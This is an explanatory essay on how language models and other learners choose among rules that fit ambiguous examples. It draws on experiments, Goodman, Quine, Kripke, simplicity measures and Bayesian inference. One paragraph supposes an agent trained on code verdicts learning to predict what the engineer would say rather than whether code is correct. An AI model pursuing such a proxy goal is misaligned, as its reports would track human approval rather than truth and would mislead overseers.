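# Which task a language model infers when the examples fit more than one rule

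## Demonstrations that fit more than one rule

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It can infer a task from a few worked examples. Someone types several inputs with the outputs they want and adds a new input, and the model continues the pattern. But a few examples nearly always fit more than one pattern, so the continuation also depends on the model's bias toward some patterns over others. Psychologists and linguists were studying the same dependence in people before language models existed, and much of the method for studying it in models comes from their work.

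Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. A prompt contains short reviews in which every positive review is of a film and is labeled 1, and every negative review is of a restaurant and is labeled 0. The prompt ends with an unlabeled positive review of a restaurant. The answer is 1 if the labels record sentiment, but 0 if they record topic. The labeled reviews fit both rules, and adding more of the same two kinds would not show which one is intended.

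Each labelled review is a *demonstration*, an input paired with the output wanted for it. A *rule* assigns an output to every input the learner might meet, including inputs that no demonstration covers. The reviews *underdetermine* the rule because at least two rules fit all of them but disagree about some new case. The *intended rule* is the one that the prompt's writer presumably had in mind. A model that follows a different one has misunderstood the user, even though its rule also fits all the reviews.

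A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to prefer one rule over another that fits equally well. The term is neutral. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, point out that data never fully determine how a learner extrapolates, so a learner with no inductive bias would have no basis for choosing an answer to a new case. An inductive bias toward one property of the input over another that predicts the labels equally well, such as sentiment over topic, is called a *feature bias*.

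A model can learn from the reviews in two ways. With *in-context learning*, the reviews are in the prompt, and the model learns the task from them without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. *Fine-tuning* means training the model further on the reviews. This changes the weights, so what the model learns carries over to later prompts, unlike with in-context learning. The reviews underdetermine the rule equally in both cases.

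### Ambiguous tasks and ambiguous inputs

An ambiguous task is easy to confuse with an ambiguous input. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) illustrates an ambiguous input with the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". A reader asked whose phone it was understands the task but cannot find the answer in the sentence. In the film and restaurant prompt, the task is ambiguous even though anyone can see that the new review is positive and concerns a restaurant.

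Ambiguous tasks and ambiguous inputs also have different remedies. A single negative film review labeled 0 would rule out topic as the basis for the labels, but no number of further demonstrations would reveal who owns the phone. Experiments on ambiguous tasks therefore have to exclude ambiguous inputs. A lukewarm restaurant review, for example, is a poor test of whether a model labels by sentiment, since a model that does might still give it either label.

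### Teaching on agreement, testing on conflict

Most of the experimental evidence on how learners choose among fitting rules comes from one design, in which the experimenter teaches with examples on which two rules agree, then tests on cases where they disagree. Wilson (2006), in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, called this the "poverty of the stimulus method" and used it on people. In one condition, participants learned a made-up language game in which a *k* sound turned into *ch* before the vowel of *cape*. Wilson then tested them on words with the vowel of *keep*, where a rule restricted to the first vowel and a rule covering both give different results. These participants extended the change to the vowel of *keep*, but others who had learned it before the vowel of *keep* did not extend it to the vowel of *cape*. The two conditions have the same logical structure, so that structure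 can't explain the difference.

Si and colleagues put the design into symbols for language models. Let h1 and h2 be two rules, each of which maps any text x to 0 or 1; say h1 is sentiment and h2 is topic. Every demonstration is a pair (x, y) with y = h1(x) = h2(x), and the two labels occur equally often. Every test item is a *conflict item*, an input for which h1(x) ≠ h2(x). Half of the conflict items have h1(x) = 1 and half have h1(x) = 0, which for the reviews means equal numbers of positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. The learner's answers on the test define a function f, and for either rule h

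$$\text{accuracy on } h = \frac{\text{number of conflict items with } f(x) = h(x)}{\text{number of conflict items}}.$$

"Accuracy" is a slightly odd word here, since neither rule is the correct one. It measures agreement with h and nothing else.

Suppose the test has 200 conflict items, 100 of each kind, and a model's answers match the sentiment rule on 150 of them. Its accuracy on sentiment is 150/200 = 0.75. There are only two labels and the rules always disagree, so the other 50 answers match the topic rule, and its accuracy on topic is 0.25. The two accuracies sum to 1 for any learner. The difference between them, here 0.5, is the measure of feature bias.

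If the two kinds of conflict item are not balanced, a preference for one label can look like a preference for one rule. A model that has learned nothing and always answers 1 agrees with sentiment on the 100 positive restaurant reviews and with topic on the 100 negative film reviews, so it scores 0.5 on each and shows no bias. With 150 restaurant reviews and 50 film reviews, the same model would have scored 0.75 on sentiment. Language models do favour particular labels, such as the one that occurs most often in the prompt or the one that came last. Si and colleagues shuffle their demonstrations and correct the model's label probabilities to offset this.

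The same design can be used for fine-tuning with little change. In *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, Warstadt and Bowman (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to sort sentences into two classes. A rule about grammatical structure and a rule about word order gave the same class for the training sentences but different classes for some of the test sentences.

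### What a score leaves open

A score of 0.75 on sentiment is compatible with several quite different learners, and not all of them are using sentiment.

Some may be using a third rule. The two features divide reviews into four kinds, of which the demonstrations cover two. That leaves two kinds free, with two possible labels each, so even a learner that attends to nothing except sentiment and topic has four rules to choose from:

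| Kind of review | Sentiment | Topic | 1 only if positive and a film | 1 if positive or a film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, film (demonstrated) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, restaurant (demonstrated) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive, restaurant (conflict) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative, film (conflict) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy on sentiment | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A learner that applies either of the last two rules perfectly scores 0.5, the same as one that guesses at random. Reporting the two kinds of conflict item separately distinguishes them, because the learner applying the rule follows sentiment on every item of one kind and on none of the other. Rules based on some other property, such as length, punctuation or a particular word, are harder to detect, and there is no limit to how many are possible. Tamkin and colleagues list this among the limitations of their experiments, which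 use two competing tasks, whereas real ambiguity may involve an infinite family of tasks.

In one of Warstadt and Bowman's tasks, some BERT classifiers gave answers that fit a rule the researchers hadn't planned for. The task concerned the word *any*, which needs a negation in sentences like theirs. BERT learned from pairs such as "Kids who saw the cats won't get any dogs" (acceptable) and "Kids who saw any cats won't get the dogs" (unacceptable). These pairs fit two rules, one requiring the negation to come before *any* and the other requiring it to stand in the right structural relation to *any*. The rules disagree on "Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs", which satisfies the first and breaks the second. Of 20 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, six sorted the test sentences consistently, and they accepted this one, as the word-order rule would. But they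 also rejected "Kids who won't see any cats get the dogs", which both rules accept. Their answers fit a third rule, roughly "accept the sentence if *any* comes near the end". If they had been scored only on sentences where the two planned rules disagree, all six would have seemed to follow word order perfectly. The third rule could also be "accept the sentence if *any* is in the main clause", since an *any* near the end of these sentences is always in the main clause.

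Warstadt and Bowman conclude that the design cannot establish that a model has adopted any particular generalization, because another generalization will always fit the test items equally well. They therefore look for agreement across unrelated tasks. If a model were using an arbitrary surface rule, and such a rule were equally likely to sort a pair of test sentences in any of the four possible ways, it would match the structural rule by chance one time in four. The probability of a match in at least three tasks out of four would be 13/256, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that chance matches are independent across tasks and that all four sortings are equally likely, and neither assumption is secure. Repetition across tasks is still about the best protection available, so a result from a single pair of features deserves less trust.

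Errors can also look like a preference for one rule. With two labels, every failure to apply one rule counts as a success for the other. A model that always goes by sentiment but misjudges it in a quarter of the reviews scores 0.75 on sentiment and 0.25 on topic, the same as a model that makes no errors but goes by topic a quarter of the time. Testing both models on new reviews of the demonstrated kinds, where the two rules give the same label, tells them apart. The first model gets a quarter of these reviews wrong, while the second gets nearly all of them right. Warstadt and Bowman ran a check of this sort and found that over 90% of such pairs were sorted correctly in every task. With three or more labels, an answer can match neither rule, so the two accuracies don't have to sum to 1 and some of these errors show up in the score.

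Then there are mixtures. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, suggest picturing a model's output as a weighted sum over tasks:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt}) \, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

They call this an over-simplification, but it matches their results. They gave three language models prompts that mixed 20 examples each of several tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming its continent, in random order. In all four sets of tasks they tried, every model put appreciable probability on the answers to at least two tasks at once. Because these prompts pooled examples of different tasks, rather than using examples that each fit two rules, the result shows that models can divide probability between tasks but not how far they do so in the film and restaurant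 case. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) supports the same view with models trained on mixtures of tasks, whose behaviour it describes as an average of two prediction strategies, each weighted by its probability.

If that picture is right, the score depends on how the experimenter reads off the answer. Suppose a model gives sentiment a weight of 0.6 and topic a weight of 0.4 on every conflict item. If the experimenter samples answers according to the model's probabilities, accuracy on sentiment will be about 0.6. If the experimenter records only the more probable label, as Si and colleagues do, accuracy will be 1.0, even though the model favours sentiment only narrowly. A score of 0.75 under this second method would mean that the weights varied, favouring sentiment on some items and topic on others.

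Finally, the learner may have no general rule and may instead label a new review the way the most similar demonstrations were labelled. Psychologists call this exemplar-based generalization. A positive restaurant review resembles the positive film reviews in sentiment and the negative restaurant reviews in topic, so its label depends on which resemblance the learner weights more heavily. Dasgupta and colleagues show that conflict items alone cannot distinguish exemplar-based generalization from the use of a rule, and they add a condition that can. A learner sees a green diamond with the made-up name "dax" and a purple circle with the name "fep", and must name a green circle. Colour and shape are equally good guides. The added condition also includes a purple diamond named "fep". Diamonds now have both names, so a learner that uses rules should go by colour and answer "dax". The purple diamond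 doesn't help a learner that goes by similarity, because it shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle. Dasgupta and colleagues compare accuracy in this condition with accuracy in a baseline where the learner has seen only green and purple diamonds, and where both kinds of learner should answer "dax". A larger drop in accuracy from the baseline means that the learner relies more on similarity, and no drop indicates a rule. The equivalent test for the reviews would be to add negative film reviews labelled 0 and check whether the answers on positive restaurant reviews change.

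*From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses prompts that set up a related contrast for language models, between composing endings and copying the closest example. Each prompt assigns invented endings to words such as *big*, *one* and *many*. The model sees three of the four possible combinations and must produce the fourth on a new stem. In one prompt, the closest example is *big one zud = zud-or-um*. Composing the endings for *big* and *many* on the stem *wug* gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the endings from the closest example gives *wug-or-um*. Every prompt uses new words, endings and pairings, so a model cannot answer with a form it has memorized.

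Training can fit more than one goal, just as the examples in a prompt can fit more than one labelling rule. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes an agent trained on correct verdicts about code, which may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the human engineer would say about it. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022), which of two such functions a network learns depends on its inductive biases and on random effects such as its starting weights. It is an empirical question whether the same model resolves both kinds of ambiguity in the same way, so that its answers to an ambiguous prompt predict the goal it would learn from ambiguous training.

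## Philosophical arguments that examples cannot fix a rule

Adding one more labelled review to the film and restaurant prompt could rule out topic, but rules other than sentiment would still fit. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, Nelson Goodman, Willard Van Orman Quine and Saul Kripke each argued that a finite set of examples cannot fix a rule on its own. Goodman wrote about prediction, Quine about translation and Kripke about meaning. Their examples are similar, but their conclusions differ, and a reply that works against one argument can fail against another.

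### Grue, gavagai and quus

Goodman introduced the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Nothing has to change colour to be grue, since a grue emerald that miners first dig up after *t* would have been blue all along.

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
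2. It is not yet *t*, so every one of those emeralds is also grue.
3. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same logical form and the same positive instances.
4. The two hypotheses disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before *t*.
5. Only the prediction that those emeralds will be green is justified.
6. So the justification of a prediction cannot depend only on its instances and its logical form.

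Whether "grue" or "green" mentions a time depends on which words a person starts with, so Goodman rejected the mention of a time as a reason to prefer "green". He added the word "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before *t* and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen".

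Goodman accepted that the next emerald will be green and asked what justifies that prediction. He answered that the justification depends on the choice of categories. Goodman (1984) restated this decades later when he argued that an induction that uses the wrong categories is invalid even if its conclusion is true.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist can point at things, ask "Gavagai?" and record who agrees.

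1. All the evidence for a translation lies in what speakers are disposed to say, and to agree to, in various circumstances.
2. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so speakers would agree in the same circumstances whichever of these "gavagai" refers to.
3. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one helps only if the linguist has already translated "the same", and a different translation of "the same" can protect any of the candidates.
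4. Nothing beyond the speakers' dispositions could make one translation correct.
5. So incompatible translation manuals can fit all the evidence there could ever be, and no fact makes one of them right.

Kripke presented his argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) as one that had struck him in reading Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. That person's answers fit addition, but they also fit a function that Kripke called "quus":

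$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. A sceptic suggests that the person has always meant quus by "plus", so 5 is the answer that fits their past usage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic grants that the person remembers perfectly and calculates without error. The dispute is over whether there was anything definite to remember. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion.

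1. No facts about me determine that my word "+" means addition rather than quaddition.
2. If no facts about me determine this, then it is not true that I mean addition rather than quaddition.
3. So it is not true that I mean addition rather than quaddition.

Nearly all of the argument defends the first premise. Kripke's sceptic considers about ten kinds of fact, including past behaviour, mental images and explicit instructions. A person might say that to add is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" the person may have meant "quount", which matches counting only for the heaps met so far. Every instruction for applying a rule is another rule, which also has deviant readings.

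Kripke compared the problem with the work of Goodman and Quine. In *The Kripkenstein Paradox*, Yablo (2011) distinguishes Kripke's question from two older ones. David Hume asked why a pattern in past observations should continue at all. Goodman asked why the pattern that continues should be green rather than grue. Kripke asked why the word "green", as a particular speaker uses it, is not true of the blue emeralds that count as grue. In the reviews example, Goodman's problem is which label a good learner should give a positive restaurant review. Kripke's problem is whether any fact about the prompt's writer makes sentiment the intended rule. The definition of an intended rule assumes that there is such a fact.

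Quine's example is less like the experiments than the grue and quus examples are. Some emeralds are green but not grue, and plus and quus give different answers for 68 + 57, so both pairs have conflict items. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" have none as descriptions of a scene, because no scene contains one without the other, so no further demonstration could distinguish them. An experiment that infers rules from a model's answers can ignore this problem, as long as nobody takes the experimenter's name for a rule, such as "sentiment", as a description of how the model represents it.

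### Counting the rules that remain

Counting the possible rules also shows that examples cannot fix a rule, without relying on contrived definitions like those of grue and quus.

Suppose a review is either positive or negative, about a film or a restaurant, and long or short. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of review. A rule gives each kind a label of 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The prompt shows long and short positive film reviews with the label 1, and long and short negative restaurant reviews with the label 0. These examples fit 2⁴ = 16 rules, one for each way of labelling the other four kinds. For any unseen kind, such as a long positive restaurant review, eight of the 16 rules give the label 1 and eight give the label 0.

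A fifth labelled kind would cut the 16 rules to eight, and those would again split evenly on each remaining kind. Even after seven of the eight, two rules are left, and they disagree about the last one. With *n* yes/no features and *m* different labelled objects, the number of rules left is

$$2^{\,2^n - m}.$$

Ten binary features can describe 1,024 different objects. A learner that has seen the yes-or-no labels of 1,000 of them still has 2²⁴ (almost 17 million) rules that fit those labels.

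Now suppose a learner settles on sentiment and applies it to the four unseen kinds. Its score depends on which of the 16 rules is the true one:

| Unseen kinds labelled correctly | Number of true rules that give this score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 |

The average is two out of four. But a learner that goes by topic would produce the same table, and so would one that answers 1 to everything or picks its four answers out of a hat. David Wolpert proved a general version in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), one of a family of results known as no-free-lunch theorems. For two labels and no noise, it implies that every learning algorithm *A* has the same average error on objects outside its training data:

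$$\frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \text{error}(A, f) = \frac{1}{2},$$

where *F* is the set of all possible rules and *f* is the true one.

The result depends on giving every rule in *F* equal weight in the sum, which is a strong assumption. If all 256 rules are equally likely, each kind of review in effect gets its label from a separate toss of a fair coin, so the labels already seen carry no information about the others. With unequal weights, the result no longer holds. If sentiment is ten times as likely as each of the other 15 rules, the chance that a long positive restaurant review has the label 1 is (10 + 7)/25, or 68%. Bayesians call such weights a prior.

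So the theorem does not show that all learners are equally good in practice. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) take its lesson to be that any inductive bias suits some domains and not others. They add that general guarantees are still possible once someone has chosen a bias. Suppose a learner considers only the six rules that read a single feature, directly or in reverse. The four demonstrations eliminate all but the sentiment and topic rules, and one labeled conflict item would decide between those two. For restricted classes like this one, statistical learning theory guarantees that a learner given enough examples will probably come close to the best rule in the class.

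But that guarantee is of little use for an ambiguous prompt. It assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, and an experimenter who tests on conflict items deliberately breaks that assumption. It also compares the learner only with the best rule in its class, and that rule may be bad.

### Entrenchment, naturalness and what people do

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in successful and unsuccessful predictions for centuries, and have hardly ever used "grue" in one. When two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence, Goodman would keep the one whose predicates have the longer record of such use. The proposal doesn't forbid new vocabulary, because a new scientific term can inherit some entrenchment from related older terms.

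This does select green, but it does not explain why the predicates people happen to have used should keep working. Goodman would not have accepted that as a failure, since he thought that justifying induction meant bringing rules and accepted practice into agreement. A more practical problem is that entrenchment cannot decide between the rules that fit the reviews, because "positive" and "about a film" are both ordinary categories with a long history. Entrenchment removes contrived rivals but leaves the sensible ones that experiments on ambiguous prompts test.

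In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. Green is more natural than grue, whatever words people use. Lewis also applied the idea to Kripke's problem, arguing that a speaker means addition because it is the most natural function that fits the speaker's usage well enough. This avoids the sceptic's premise because the naturalness of addition is not a fact about the speaker.

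Appealing to naturalness requires believing that some properties are objectively more natural than others, a view many philosophers do not share. Even if some are, a learner cannot directly check which ones, so it would need a bias that already favoured them. Neither sentiment nor topic is obviously more natural than the other.

Other philosophers have tried to answer Kripke with facts about the speaker. On the dispositional view, a person means addition if they are disposed to answer with sums. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three objections from Kripke's sceptic. First, dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in within a lifetime, so everything a person would ever say also fits a function that matches addition for shorter numbers and gives 5 for those. Adding "under ideal conditions" does not help much, because nobody knows what a person with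 an enormously enlarged brain would say, and stipulating that they would carry out their intention to add assumes the thing in dispute. Second, people can be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6 may be adding badly, but if their answers determine what they mean, they are correctly computing something else. Third, meaning addition is supposed to settle what a person ought to say, while a disposition is only a fact about what they will say.

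How much these objections matter depends on what one wants to know about the model. Predicting its next answers requires knowing only how it is disposed to answer, not how it ought to answer. The objection about mistakes is harder to avoid, because a model that misjudges sentiment can get the same score on conflict items as one that sometimes goes by topic. Testing the model on the kinds of reviews shown in the examples can distinguish the two only if a model that goes by sentiment makes mistakes about as often on those reviews as on conflict items.

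Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepts that no fact about a speaker settles which function the speaker means, and he turns to the community instead. People may say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Jones can then be wrong, because others can disagree. Simon Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are finite too, so its members' agreement also fits a function that departs from addition at very large numbers. Whatever seems right to the whole community will also count as right, which was the complaint about the isolated individual. Wright (1984) likewise holds that, for objective meaning, the community ultimately does no better than a would-be private linguist. Agreement still gives a workable standard for everyday use. An engineer who calls sentiment the intended rule can mean that the prompt's writer, and others who know its purpose,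 would label new reviews by sentiment.

### Simplicity depends on the language of description

There are two objections to the common first reply to grue and quus, which is that a learner should choose the simplest rule that fits, and that green and addition are simpler. Kripke thought this reply missed the sceptic's point. Simplicity can help someone choose between hypotheses about what a speaker meant, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be about. The reply looks more promising as advice about prediction, but a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to state it, as "grue" and "bleen" show.

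The reviews have the same problem. If we describe each review by its sentiment and its topic, the sentiment rule and the topic rule each need one feature. If we instead describe each review by its topic and by whether it "matches", where positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews match and the others do not, we keep exactly the same information. The topic rule still needs one feature, but the sentiment rule becomes "1 if it is a film review that matches or a restaurant review that does not". Someone who prefers the shortest rule will then choose topic. Rejecting "matches" because it sounds artificial requires a judgement about which features are natural, and simplicity was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

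A more sophisticated measure is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of an object *x* in a programming language *L*, written K_L(x), is the length of the shortest program in *L* that outputs *x*. It still depends on the language, but there is a limit to how much. By the invariance theorem, for any two universal languages *L* and *M* there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

$$|K_L(x) - K_M(x)| \le c.$$

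This is because a programmer can write an interpreter for *M* in *L* and put it in front of any program in *M*. The interpreter's length does not depend on the program that follows it, and the same is true of an interpreter for *L* written in *M*.

The theorem guarantees that if one rule is more than 2*c* bits shorter than another in *L*, it is also shorter in *M*. For objects whose complexity keeps growing, the constant becomes a negligible part of the total. But the theorem does not guarantee the order of short rules. Suppose *c* is 1,000 bits, and the shortest programs in *L* for green and grue are 50 and 90 bits long. The gap of 40 bits is far below 2,000, so grue may well be shorter in *M*. There is also no upper limit on *c* across all pairs of languages, since anyone can design a language with a one-symbol command for grue. An eight-bit table and a short program to print it are enough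 to state any of the 256 rules about reviews, so their complexities differ too little for the theorem to guarantee their order.

Sterkenburg and colleagues apply this old problem to a current explanation of why neural networks work. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, which is called benign interpolation. Classical theory can explain good performance on new data when the learner's class of rules is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels. But Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that standard image networks can fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, so their class of rules is extremely flexible. Several researchers have therefore suggested that training favours simple rules among those that fit, which they describe as a form of Occam's razor.

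Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simple" has changed its meaning. In the classical theory it describes a whole class of rules, and a theorem connects the class's simplicity with performance on new data. The individual rules can be arbitrarily complicated, provided the class as a whole has little flexibility. A class can also look simpler than it is. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, yet for any number of points there is some set of that size on which they can produce every pattern of two labels. In the newer explanations "simple" describes a single rule, for instance one with small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity with good performance without also making assumptions about the problem. They don't prove that such a theorem is impossible, but they doubt that there is one, because how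 simple a rule is depends on the language used to describe it.

The same preference for small weights can select different rules, depending on how the features are coded. In linear regression with at least as many features as examples, the usual training method, started from zero, finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. A linear model of the reviews could have one weight for sentiment and one for topic, with a target of +1 for the positive film reviews and −1 for the negative restaurant reviews. If both features are coded as +1 and −1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5, and a positive restaurant review scores zero. If topic is recoded as +2 and −2, the smallest weights become 0.2 for sentiment and 0.4 for topic. The same review now scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model follows topic. If sentiment is recoded instead, the model follows sentiment.

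The world may be simple in the relevant way, or people may collect and organise data so that simple patterns tend to hold. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss both ideas and find the first hard to believe at that level of generality. They also consider the more modest view that particular biases suit particular domains. In support, they cite work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of a common type of network is nearly optimal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Evidence can support or count against this finding because it concerns particular networks and data. The general principle "prefer the simplest rule" cannot be tested in this way until somebody specifies the language in which the rules are described.

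### When the demonstrator may also make mistakes

So far, every demonstration has been correct. But people who demonstrate a task make slips and have systematic biases, and allowing for these errors leaves many more rules possible. Of the 256 rules about reviews, 16 fit the four labelled kinds exactly. If one of the four labels may be wrong, there are five possible sets of correct labels, so 5 × 16 = 80 rules remain. If any number of them may be wrong, all 256 rules remain.

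Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, develop this into a general result about goals. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer a reward function, a score for each action in each situation that represents what the person wants. They call the person's behaviour a policy, π, and suppose that the observer knows it completely. A planner, *p*, is whatever turns a reward function *R* into a policy, and it includes all the person's skill, bias and irrationality. To explain the behaviour is to find a pair with

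$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward. For example, a chess player who keeps losing may be trying to win and failing, or trying to lose and succeeding, and a record of the games fits both explanations.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. Other ambiguity disappears once the observer has watched a perfectly rational agent in enough environments. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains after any amount of observation, because the observer in their setting can already predict everything the person will do. It could also lead to large losses. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that, whatever policy an assistant adopts, some reward function consistent with the evidence would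 make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

One would hope that a preference for simple explanations could exclude the silly pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and find that it favours them. Three degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
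| Does π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Is perfectly irrational and always does what they least want |

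Short programs can build each of these from π, and any explanation of π has to contain enough information to produce π anyway. Any pair (*p*, *R*) also has a reversed version. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as if its sign were reversed, the pair (−*p*, −*R*) gives the same behaviour and takes only a few more bits to state. For example, if a person can sensibly be described as wanting health and often giving in to temptation, they can also be described, at nearly the same length, as wanting illness and usually failing to get it.

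These results depend on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. A language could be designed to make the sensible pair the shortest. They therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number have short programs. This restriction is fair, and a specially designed language would hardly solve the problem, since its designer would need to know the right answer in advance.

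They also claim, less convincingly, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture, and support it by pointing out that such an explanation must contain many separate facts about human bias and that people disagree about what is rational. One could reply that these facts shape behaviour and so are already part of π. If the most compact description of a person's behaviour is in terms of their goals and biases, the sensible pair might be nearly as short as the degenerate ones. Simplicity would then no longer count against the sensible pair, but it would not single it out either, because the degenerate and reversed pairs would be about equally short.

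Another possible reply is to look beyond behaviour, for example at the brain processes that produce it. The theorem does not cover this additional evidence, which could show that a person actually compares options before acting. An observer would still have to decide which quantity in the brain counts as what the person wants.

People infer preferences all the time and often agree with one another, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, such as what a mistake looks like and which goals are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them will be enough to infer preferences. The most common one in machine learning is that people make random errors but choose better actions more often. It explains some behaviour well but fails when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, because an observer who assumes that errors are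 random concludes that the person wants the result.

### The bias of a particular learner

The arguments from Goodman's emeralds and the 256 rules apply equally to every learner. They show that a learner must have some bias if it prefers one rule over others that also fit the examples, but they do not identify that bias. They also cannot explain a lopsided result like the one from Wilson's language game.

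Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small language model on strings made up of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. Every such string obeys two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s are equal, and no *a* comes after a *b*. They gave the model prompts that already broke the ordering rule, such as *abaa*, and checked whether it would still complete them with equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s. Such prompts never occur in the training distribution, so a model can complete them in any way without affecting its training or test score.

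The model made the numbers equal in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained model never did. Reizinger and colleagues also trained one model with extra data that encouraged equal numbers and another with data that discouraged them. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the original model, but they made the numbers equal at very different rates. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the original model's 43.7% to its inductive biases, which the experiment does not identify. A different network or grammar could give a different figure.

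## The Bayesian account of choosing among rules that fit

Bayesian statistics can express an inductive bias as a prior over rules. It also shows how examples can favour one rule over another even when both fit.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Let *h* be a rule and *D* the examples. The *prior*, P(h), is how probable the learner takes the rule to be before seeing the examples. The *likelihood*, P(D | h), is how probable those particular examples would be if *h* were the true rule. The *posterior*, P(h | D), is how probable the rule is after the learner has seen them. Bayes' rule connects the three:

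$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

The sum runs over every rule that the learner considers. It has the same value whichever rule we ask about, so it cancels when we compare two:

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)}.$$

If the examples contain no errors, a rule that contradicts one of them has a likelihood of zero, which rules it out. The rules that remain can differ in their priors, their likelihoods or both. A Bayesian learner can make predictions without picking one of them. It finds the probability that a new review has the label 1 by adding up the posteriors of all the rules that give the review that label.

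### When the examples come from the rule

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes a game with the numbers from 1 to 100. A computer program accepts the numbers that satisfy a simple rule. The learner sees a few random examples of accepted numbers and has to work out which other numbers the program accepts.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. They fit "even", which has 50 members, and "powers of two" (from 2 to 64), which has six. If each example is an independent random draw from the members of the true rule, any particular member has a probability of 1 divided by the rule's size. For *n* examples that all belong to *h*, the likelihood is therefore

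$$P(D \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n},$$

where |h| is the number of members. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*. Narrower rules gain on broader ones with every example that fits both. If the rule were "even", it would be quite a coincidence for four random even numbers all to be powers of two.

Each example multiplies the odds in favour of "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8.3. Suppose the learner starts out thinking "even" 100 times as probable, and considers no other rules:

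| Examples seen | Likelihood ratio for "powers of two" | Posterior of "powers of two" | Probability that 10 belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 1 | 8.3 | 8% | 92% |
| 2 | 69 | 41% | 59% |
| 3 | 579 | 85% | 15% |
| 4 | 4,823 | 98% | 2% |

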